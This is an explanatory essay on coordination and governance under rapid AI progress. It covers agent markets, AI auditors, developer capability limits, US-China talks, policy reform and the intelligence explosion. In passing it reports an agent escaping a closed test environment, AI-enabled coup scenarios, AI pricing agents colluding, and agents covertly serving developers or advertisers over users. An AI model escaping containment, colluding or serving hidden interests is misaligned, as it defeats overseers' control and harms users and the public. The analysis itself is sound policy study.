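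Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, the *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcomes. But every model tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. A market like that would reward businesses for speed even when customers wanted better offers.

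In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave five AI agents a lake holding up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they left each month doubled, up to that limit, so together the agents could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models overfished until the stock collapsed. Across this game and two similar ones, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk, as Ostrom found with people. They also did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did.

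These models are more than two years old, and their failures seem to have come largely from poor foresight. Newer models have much better foresight, which would help with the lake, where five careful planners can see that restraint leaves them better off, but not with the three-period example, where B attacks because it can see what is coming.

### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six tools that near-term AI might make possible. One of them, confidential monitoring, is aimed at the problem of secrets. Two rivals agree on a list of questions and hire an AI auditor. The auditor reads one side's files, asks for anything that seems missing, and reports to both sides its answers and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Its operators then delete the files.

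An auditor like this could have told Russia in 1904 that Japan had an even chance of winning a war, without revealing Japan's plan of attack. Japan would have had good reason to agree to the audit, since the finding would have improved its bargaining position.

Weaker governments might refuse, but if everyone knows that a cheap and reliable check exists, refusing looks like weakness. The strongest governments accept the check, then the next strongest accept so that nobody takes them for the weakest, and so on. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out this logic in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The logic works better for strength than for resolve, because no file records how many casualties a country will accept.

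The hardest part is knowing that the files are real, since Japan could have shown the auditor convincing fakes. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests starting with prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. It considers the really useful versions of confidential monitoring technically difficult because they would have to be extremely reliable.

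Physical evidence is harder to fake. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers follow rules on training AI. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's account of the run. If 1 per cent of the chips held traces of a forbidden run, inspecting 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would still need a complete list of chips and the kind of access that Gorbachev eventually gave missile inspectors.

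### Making promises automatic

Software can sometimes make a promise believable by taking the decision away from the person who made the promise. Suppose the two rivals in the arms-race game from the first section can hand their choice to a shared program. The program holds back for both if both use it, but races on behalf of a rival who uses it alone.

If B has handed over its choice, A gets 3 by doing the same and only 1 by racing. If B hasn't, the program races for A, which is A's best option anyway. So handing over the choice is never worse for A and sometimes much better, and the same is true for B. The program therefore removes the prisoner's dilemma, which a promise to hold back left unchanged.

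Game theorists call such a program a mediator. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that people who build AI agents should adopt ideas like this to make systems of agents fairer and more efficient. It applies these ideas to bargaining between language models.

The program works only if it controls what happens. It can control two trading agents on one exchange, because no order goes through without it, but it can't control two armies, because a general can switch it off.

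Forethought's plan for cheap arbitration has a similar limit. The parties to a contract would put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until they have done what they agreed. In a dispute, an AI judge would read the contract, collect records, question both sides and release the money to the winner. The loser could pay for a human review or go to court. Forethought thinks current models can do basic versions of much of this, but they are weak at weighing conflicting evidence about events outside the digital world, and nobody can yet verify that they are neutral.

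Escrow could in principle help A in the three-period example. If A left a deposit worth 0.2 that B would receive as soon as A demanded more than its share, B could wait without ending up worse off. But by the second period A would be strong enough to threaten almost anyone who held the deposit. Krier acknowledges a domestic version of this problem, which the economist Daron Acemoglu has written about. A ruler can't make a binding contract with citizens, because the ruler controls the courts that would enforce it. Krier hopes that public records and automated auditing would make it riskier for a ruler to break a promise. That seems right where voters or judges can still punish the ruler.

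### Will AI developers limit themselves?

The companies building the most advanced AI face most of these obstacles. Each may prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to do so alone. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit.

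*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company argues that cautious developers will fall behind without shared rules.

Any limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity*, which captures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called loss. Two companies can compare scores only if they test their models on the same text and count words, or pieces of words, in the same way.

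Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he accepted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Revealing a secret that could help competitors is more convincing than talk. Within about two weeks, Anthropic, a competitor, published its own scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures.

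Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by spending more on the second stage.

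Finding a better measure is a technical problem, and the two companies are well placed to make progress on it. Monitoring is also advancing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own risk staff. They would be a human version of Forethought's auditor, though Anthropic could presumably stop inviting them.

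The proposal is much weaker on commitment. As Constantin points out, it doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The education technologist Stephen Downes more bluntly called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a comment with the same title as OpenAI's post.

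Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A company that breaks such a public promise may lose staff and customers, and Fearon lists this kind of embarrassment among the things that can make a statement believable. But nobody knows whether those losses would outweigh the profits from being first.

### Washington and Beijing

A government could fine companies that broke a limit, as long as it didn't fear that another country's companies would overtake its own. That makes an agreement between the United States and China especially important.

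The US and China have begun to talk about AI. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, this did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

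A channel for reporting incidents is the easiest part of an agreement, because both governments want to know whether a strange event is an accident or an attack. A rule requiring humans to take part in military decisions would be very hard to check, because an officer who approved every target the machine suggested within two seconds would still technically comply. A weapon's owner could also replace its software the day after an inspection. Satellites could verify compliance with SALT I partly because nobody can replace a missile silo that quickly.

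Large data centres are more like silos in that satellites can find them, because they take years to build and use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can't see what the chips are computing, so a limit on training runs could combine satellite images with checks on the chips. The two governments have announced no such arrangement, and better inspection technology would help only if both wanted a limit.

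### Cartels, coups and better agents

Forethought warns that tools for coordination would also help people who should not coordinate. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices high by punishing any rival that cut its prices. They typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 also came to set high prices.

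AI could also help military officers organise a coup. Officers who would support one may stay loyal because it is dangerous to ask colleagues whether they would join. A confidential agent that collected their answers, and revealed them only if enough officers were willing, would remove that danger. Citizens could use the same tool to organise resistance to a coup. Designers can't simply remove the privacy that would hide a conspiracy, because it would also let rivals trust an auditor. Forethought thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms for carefully chosen tools, but says the question is open.

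An agreement among AI companies to slow down could also look like a cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. Outsiders would need to see the terms to judge whether the limits protected the public or the companies' profits.

Richer and stronger parties may also have better agents. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), had language models negotiate purchases and found that some got their users much better deals than others did. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests public vouchers for people who can't afford an agent. The phone comparison is not very reassuring, because a billionaire can pay for a model to think for longer, or run a thousand copies of it.

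Even an expensive agent may not be loyal to its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025) point out in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that an agent may also serve its developer, the platform it runs on or an advertiser, and that its user may be unable to tell. If both sides in a dispute used agents from the same company, that company could influence the settlement.

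### The speed of change

In the three-period example, the speed of A's rise matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning still rises from 0.6 to 0.95, but reaches only 0.8 in the second period and 0.95 in the third. In the second period B could still expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting, so A would have to offer it at least that much. Peace is then worth up to 1.3 to B, more than the 1.1 it would get from attacking at once.

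| A's chance of winning in each period | B's average gain from fighting now | The most B can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6, 0.95, 0.95** | 1.1 | 1.0 | B attacks |
| **0.6, 0.8, 0.95** | 1.1 | 1.3 | A deal is possible |

AI could produce the first pattern if a country gained a decisive military advantage within months. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and concludes that the risk of war before any state develops superintelligence is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. The argument assumes that a rival would foresee the advantage and believe it could prevent it by force. Governments may be too unsure of either to attack.

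Limits like those OpenAI proposes could make the second pattern more likely. If every developer had to stop at each threshold and demonstrate its safeguards, a leader would gain its advantage in smaller steps, and its rivals would have more time to bargain. Both sides would need to trust whoever checked the thresholds. Forethought expects such trust to grow slowly, through low-stakes uses such as informal disputes and office thermostats, and thinks diplomats will probably adopt these tools later than businesses.

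## Why do better institutions go unadopted, and would AI change that?

Some reforms need neither new technology nor trust between rivals, and governments still don't adopt them. One example is the congestion charge, a fee for driving in a crowded area at busy times. Every car that joins a jam slows the cars behind it, and without a charge its driver pays nothing for the delay. The Kent Clark Center's *Congestion Pricing* polled a panel of economists, most in Europe, on whether more such charges would make citizens better off on average if the proceeds went to cutting other taxes. Of the 45 who answered, 42 agreed and none disagreed.

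The economist William Vickrey recommended such charges in the 1950s, but only a handful of large cities have them. John Van Reenen, a member of the panel, said the idea "Just lacks political will". Another member, Charles Wyplosz, stressed the words "on average", because the charges hurt some people and benefit others. Politicians who hold back may therefore understand the economics but be thinking about who would lose.

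### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s how a few people can block a reform that would help millions. In *collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry that summarises his theory, he points out that people who share an interest don't automatically act on it. Each benefits whether or not they help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

Suppose a tariff on sugar costs 10 million households $5 a year each and earns five producers $8 million a year each. Abolishing it would save households $50 million a year and cost producers $40 million. If defending the tariff takes $2 million of lobbying, any one producer could pay for all of it and still profit. A household would save only $5 a year, and its own efforts would almost never decide the matter. If those efforts had a one in a million chance of abolishing the tariff, they would be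 worth 0.0005 cents a year to the household.

Large groups sometimes organise, but Olson found that those that last nearly always have *selective incentives*, which reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. Trade unions have often made membership a condition of employment, and doctors' associations offer their members journals and insurance. Consumers have nothing comparable, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation that mainly served their interests.

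AI could make organising much cheaper. For about a cent, an agent could read every bill, tell a household what the sugar tariff costs it, and write to its representative. But a cent is still 2,000 times what the letter is worth to a household that cares only about the $5 it loses to the tariff. The lower cost matters more to people who campaign because they think something is unfair. Even then, representatives may learn little from a million machine-written letters, and sugar producers can use AI too.

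Farmers offer a precedent for easier organising, which has benefited them at the expense of taxpayers and shoppers. Adam Smith noticed that merchants in a town could easily combine against the public, while farmers were too scattered to do so. Olson thinks better transport and communications have since reduced that handicap in rich countries. Organised farmers there have used their influence to win subsidies and tariffs.

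Olson's theory fits tariffs better than congestion charges. The drivers who would pay a congestion charge are numerous and scattered, like the people who would benefit, so something else must explain why cities hesitate to adopt one.

### When voters don't know whether they will gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that a majority can reject a reform it would later support, even if every voter is rational and doesn't mind taking risks. Suppose there are 100 voters, and 49 know that a reform will bring them 1 each. Among the other 51 voters, 10 will gain 1 and 41 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 51 therefore expects an average loss of about 0.61, which is (41 − 10)/51, and votes against. The reform fails by 51 to 49. If it had passed, 59 people would have gained and voted to keep it.

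Uncertainty can also help a reform that turns out to be unpopular. Suppose 10 voters know they will gain 4 each, while among the other 90, 20 will gain 4 and 70 will lose 1. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.11, so all 100 vote in favour. Once the reform is in place, 70 of them discover that they have lost, and they can vote to repeal it. Voters who reject a reform don't learn who would have gained or lost, so they have no reason to decide differently next time. This asymmetry creates a bias towards the status quo.

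Fernandez and Rodrik developed the theory to explain a puzzle about trade. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened the economy to foreign trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. These are the leading successes, and a list that included failed reforms might look quite different. A later comment with the same main title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), uses the same trade model to argue that uncertainty can also help a reform last. Once a reform is in place, people move into activities that benefit from it, and then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it with full information beforehand.

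AI forecasts could help by telling the 51 uncertain voters whether they would gain or lose, but only if the forecasts are fairly accurate. Suppose each voter's forecast has the same chance of being right, and everybody knows that chance.

| Chance that the forecast is right | People told they will gain | Share of them who really will | Votes for the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No forecast** | – | – | 49 |
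| **75%** | 18 | 42% | 49 |
| **90%** | 13 | 69% | 62 |
| **100%** | 10 | 100% | 59 |

A forecast that is right 75 per cent of the time changes no votes, because losers so outnumber winners among the 51 that most of the people forecast to win would in fact lose. Forecasts change votes only if they are right more than 41 times in 51, or about 80 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, the reform gets more votes than it would with a perfect forecast, because about four losers wrongly expect to gain.

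The weak results of the Fragile Families Challenge suggest that many forecasts about individuals would fall short of 80 per cent, although the effect of a toll on a known journey is easier to predict than a child's grades. The 41 losers would also learn from accurate forecasts that they stand to lose, which would give them a reason to organise.

### What changed people's minds about congestion charges

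Stockholm introduced a congestion charge without asking the voters first. The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election that there would be no road tolls. The small Green party then demanded a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. The opposition, confident of winning, called for a referendum, and the city scheduled the vote for after the trial (Eliasson 2014, *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*).

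The trial began in January 2006. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22 per cent, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. That September, 53 per cent voted to keep the charge. Public opinion eventually went from two-thirds against to more than two-thirds in favour, and the parties that had opposed the charge later agreed to raise it.

This case fits Fernandez and Rodrik's theory, in which voters discover that they have gained, less well than it seems to. Eliasson found that people's own interests and their beliefs about whether the charge worked explained only a small part of the change in opinion. The people he surveyed were unaware of about three-quarters of the fall in their car trips and more than half of the change in their attitudes. He suggests that the public came to see the charge differently, for instance as a measure to protect the environment instead of as another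 tax.

New York had similar results after it introduced its congestion charge in January 2025. Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, surveyed the same people before and after. The charge cut driving times by 2 to 10 per cent, depending on the time of day and week. Support rose from 38 to 41 per cent, and opposition fell by 8 percentage points. People whose own commutes became quicker noticed the improvement, but they were no more likely than others to become supporters.

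Information about the city as a whole had a larger effect. Yang showed randomly chosen respondents a simple graphic of how the charge had reduced driving times, mostly on routes they didn't use, and this made them 9 percentage points more likely to support it. That is three times the rise in support that followed the launch, though respondents answered immediately after seeing the graphic.

This kind of information is more promising than individual forecasts of gains and losses, because an AI adviser could give it to every voter. Yang also found that in London, support before the charge was lower where people stood to gain more from it. She thinks that drivers who would switch to public transport did not realise how much traffic would fall when others did the same. An adviser could correct that mistake, but voters may be less willing to believe a prediction than the New York graphic, which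 reported something that had already happened.

Experience of a policy doesn't always win it majority support. *Congestion pricing reduces traffic and congestion* reports that Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced a congestion charge in 2013, and 57 per cent voted against it the following year. Support had risen since the launch, but not to a majority. The council kept the charge anyway, largely to protect the funding for a new rail tunnel.

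### Compensating the losers

In the 100-voter example, the winners could pay the losers. The 59 winners gain 59 in total and the 41 losers lose 41, so the winners could give each loser 1.1 and still keep about 0.24 each. AI could help a government work out who had lost and by how much, which would waste less money than paying everyone the same.

But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that the winners from a reform may not keep compensating the losers. Once the reform is in place, the winners are a majority and can vote to end the payments. A government can reduce this risk by paying in advance, or by spending the money on something that is hard to undo. Stockholm put its congestion charge revenue towards a new bypass, which pleased some of the drivers who were paying the charge.

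Compensating the people who lose from a reform can help it pass even if they don't deserve the money, and forecasting can't settle whether they do. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The payment made abolition easier to pass, but few people would now call it just.

### Why citizens can't pay a dictator to leave

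Of those who lose from institutional reform, rulers are the hardest to compensate. If bargaining always worked, a dictator and the citizens would agree on the institutions that made the country richest and share the gains. Economists call this idea the political Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase's argument about polluters and their neighbours. Daron Acemoglu, in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), argues that it fails because no higher authority can make the ruler keep the bargain.

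Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the dictator takes 30. With independent courts and free elections it would produce 150, but the dictator would lose power and get nothing. The citizens could pay the dictator 40 a year to leave and still have 110 instead of 70. But once the dictator has gone, they have no reason to keep paying. If the dictator keeps control of the army to guarantee the payments, he hasn't given up power and can demand more than 40. Both sides can foresee this, so they make no deal and the country keeps producing 100.

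Augusto Pinochet's retirement shows how fragile such guarantees are. He left Chile's presidency in 1990, protected by an amnesty law for the military, and later became a senator for life. British police arrested him in London in 1998, and Chile's courts stripped him of his immunity after he returned home. Many people welcomed this, but it also gave other dictators a reason to distrust similar promises.

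Laboratory evidence supports Acemoglu's argument. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports an experiment in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them meant giving up some power. However, the players knew that the experimenter would enforce the rules.

AI can't easily take the experimenter's role in a real country. Software could release payments to a former dictator from a fund abroad, but somebody would have to fill the fund before he left, and a foreign court could freeze it. Twenty years of payments at 40 a year come to 800, eight times the country's annual output. AI might even make a bargain less likely. Rulers sometimes share power because they need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and they would need it less if machines did more of their work.

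### How fast laws and AI models change

Even reforms that overcome these obstacles usually take years, and AI changes faster than that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

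The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. If the length of task that AI can complete triples every year, it will grow more than fourfold during the sixteen-month delay to December 2027.

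The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, only four months later. Legislators can evidently act quickly when hardly anyone opposes a rule and companies can comply without waiting for new technical standards. The high-risk duties depended on detailed standards that weren't ready.

International rules take even longer. Governments at the United Nations in Geneva spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, before agreeing in November 2026 to start work on rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, describes an all-night session that failed to produce a mandate for a binding treaty. The states settled for an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.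 Ziegler (2026) is little more positive about the outcome in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

A treaty had wide support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. The problem was that all 128 parties to the convention have to agree. If each had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, and they decided independently, all 128 would accept it only 28 per cent of the time.

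AI could quickly draft many compromise texts and find the wording with the fewest objections, but it couldn't make Russia want a binding treaty. Willing states can go ahead without the others, as they did in the 1990s when they negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines in little more than a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### Which delays are waste?

Some of the time law-making takes is useful. People need time to learn what a government plans to do and to object, courts need time to hear appeals, and officials need time to notice mistakes. A delay is wasted if nobody uses it for such things, as when a form sits in a pile for six months.

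New York's congestion charge had delays of both sorts. The state legislature authorised it in 2019. The federal government then took almost two years to decide what kind of environmental review the plan needed. The review took another two years and filled about 4,000 pages. In June 2024, weeks before the charge was due to start, Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it. She revived the plan later that year at $9 a day instead of $15.

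AI could have greatly shortened the review and helped residents find the pages about their own street. The governor's pause is harder to classify, because it delayed quicker journeys by months but also responded to voters, most of whom opposed the charge, and produced a lower price. Amodei's term "human constraints" covers both the paperwork and the voters, but only the paperwork is purely an obstacle.

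Slow procedures can also protect a reform. The Trump administration tried to end New York City's congestion charge soon after it began. Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected the attempt in November 2026. A government that abolished courts' power to delay its plans would also remove this protection from its predecessors' reforms.

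Waiting sometimes leads to better rules for AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Caleb Watney gives an example in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Two or three years ago, most AI safety researchers wanted developers to train models on safety research so that the models would understand what people wanted. Many now oppose this, because the same texts can teach a model to evade safeguards. A law requiring the practice would already look like a mistake.

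### AI in government offices

Governments are already using AI to do routine work faster. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In trials at several English councils, a tool called Extract took about three minutes to turn each old planning document or map into usable data, a task that usually takes staff one to two hours. The Consult tool, which sorts replies to public consultations, has produced similar savings.

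It is less clear that the public gets faster decisions. The 26 minutes were the civil servants' own estimate, and the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence of higher productivity when it evaluated its use of Copilot. If a planning committee meets once a month, preparing its papers in a day instead of a week may not change the decision date. Residents can also use AI to object to planning applications. The Guardian reported in 2025 on a British service that writes objections for £45, and officials have to consider every objection they receive.

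Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates a decision without keeping the checks that slowed it down. From 2015, the scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year to identify those who had been overpaid benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported earning nothing. The system sent her a debt notice and left her to prove it wrong.

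At its peak the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as officials had previously handled in a year. Tribunals ruled against such debts in individual cases, but the department kept using the method until 2019. The government later agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a modern AI model would probably have spotted the error if asked, but the tribunals had spotted it too and the department didn't act on their findings.

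### Building institutions faster, or going around them

Watney, head of public policy at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks people can build better institutions deliberately and much faster than usual. He says conflicts over values must go through the democratic process, but many disputes about AI policy are really about what AI will do next. For those, he wants institutions that can learn quickly and reverse their mistakes.

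He proposes giving the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation enough staff and money to do its job, which he estimates would cost about $84 million a year. He thinks this hasn't happened because of inertia and a lack of political attention. He also wants an agency to investigate AI accidents, as one already does for plane crashes, and two or three organisations to compete at carrying out the same mission in different ways. This competition would give institutions some of the rapid testing that Nelson thought they lacked.

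Watney also wants reformers to prepare laws in advance, because major changes tend to come in bursts after a crisis. The Soviet satellite Sputnik led the United States to create NASA within a year. He also cites the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and which Congress passed within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, though he takes no position on whether it was a good law. The government later relied on one section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of this only in 2013, and Congress stopped it only in 2015. A law prepared in advance might have had better safeguards, but the people who write such laws gain a lot of influence over what a frightened legislature passes.

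The same concern applies to Watney's suggestion that some technical institutions could start outside government, where they can grow faster, and join it later if necessary. Voters have no say over a private funder's choice of staff or mission. But Watney also wants strong checks on power, including a Congress with enough expertise to oversee how the president uses AI.

Others worry more about leaders bypassing slow institutions altogether. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed many people's help to seize power, and that some of those people may refuse. AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check if they obeyed only the leader. Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this, and designers could build systems that refuse illegal orders. But an office that replaces most of its staff with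 AI loses people who might have objected or told a journalist.

A smaller case from 2025 shows how a shortcut can weaken ordinary checks. ProPublica reported that an engineer in the US government's cost-cutting team, DOGE, built an AI tool to pick out contracts that the veterans' department could cancel. The tool read only the first few pages of each contract and valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000. Officials said they reviewed its suggestions before cancelling anything, but they had little time to do so.

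Stockholm introduced its congestion charge before the public had consented to it, but still gave voters a real choice. The trial was short enough for people to remember what the streets had been like before, and everyone knew when they would vote. The city also switched the charge off several weeks before the referendum, so a no vote would have kept it off without anyone in power having to act.

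## What follows if technology advances faster than the ability to govern it?

If AI makes technology advance much faster, governments may face larger decisions with less time to learn from trials like Stockholm's, where voters saw the effects of a congestion charge for several months before deciding whether to keep it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. They expect human thought, elections and official procedures to speed up far less.

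### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would last about seven months, and astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis would take 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

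The danger comes from technology speeding up more than human thought. If everything sped up tenfold, including thought, history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare uneven acceleration to a century in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official schedules might also not get much faster. In 2020 the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

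The delay that Ogburn called cultural lag would matter much more. If technology advanced ten times faster, a law that took five years to pass would arrive after as much technical change as now happens in fifty years.

Technology would also advance unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Amodei, expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments than in mathematics or computer science.

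### Where the estimate comes from

The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold a year, because models of a given ability become roughly ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. If AI comes to do as much research as all human researchers together, and its output keeps growing at anything like this rate, the total amount of research will soon increase enormously.

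More research doesn't bring proportionally more progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and each discovery leaves harder ones for later. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard formula from growth economics:

g = αS^0.75 / A^2.4

Here g is the rate of technological progress, S is the amount of research, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Making progress ten times faster immediately requires 21.5 times as much research, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Keeping up that pace as problems get harder then requires research to grow by 40 per cent a year, or a further 29-fold over a decade. To fit a century of progress into ten years, research must therefore reach about 620 times its starting level by the end of the decade.

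Even the conservative scenario goes far beyond that. It assumes companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and AI doesn't improve its own software in a self-sustaining way. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. By the formula, that would bring more than three centuries of progress.

### Would laboratories keep up?

The formula treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version that gives thinking a weight of 70 per cent and laboratories and other physical work the remaining 30. If the physical work didn't grow, thinking would have to increase about 7,000-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far less than ten million.

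However, that version assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. If the two are harder to substitute, total research effort has a limit. In the kind of formula that Kording and Marinescu use, with the same weights and r = −0.25, it could not exceed about 120 times its starting level, well short of 620, until somebody built more laboratories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse report another version, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in research then makes progress only about 13 times faster, before accounting for problems getting harder. They concede that in this version the case "no longer seems clear".

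They reply that AI could make much better use of each laboratory by planning experiments in great detail, reusing old data and replacing some tests with simulations. The rewards would also attract investment in robots and equipment. Finally, they point out that a century of progress is an average, so mathematics and computing could supply most of it even if medicine made no progress. This last reply keeps the forecast plausible but makes it less alarming, because a century of progress in mathematics would put much less pressure on governments than the same amount of progress in weapons.

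The estimate also depends on AI learning to do nearly all the thinking that researchers do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely within two decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

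### Why governments can't leave it all to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if AI does become that capable, and does what people want, it makes sense to leave some of the problems it causes for it to solve. For instance, there is little point in searching for years by hand for a drug that AI will soon find in a week. But some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a government, and would then control whatever more advanced AI came later.

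Some opportunities for agreement also disappear. Suppose the United States and China each have a chance of winning a race to superintelligence. Either might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future wealth to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, because even a fifth would be vast. They could both gain from agreeing now to share. Once one has won, it has no reason to offer the other anything. Even a promise made beforehand would face Fearon's commitment problem, because the winner could later break it.

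### A future that nobody chose

When governments can't reach such agreements, competition determines what happens. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a world an *evolutionary future* if competition has taken it "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes some competition, such as elections or markets that a society has set up on purpose.

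Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support more people and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that nobody made a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A band that foresaw the harm and refused to farm would probably have lost its land to neighbours who farmed.

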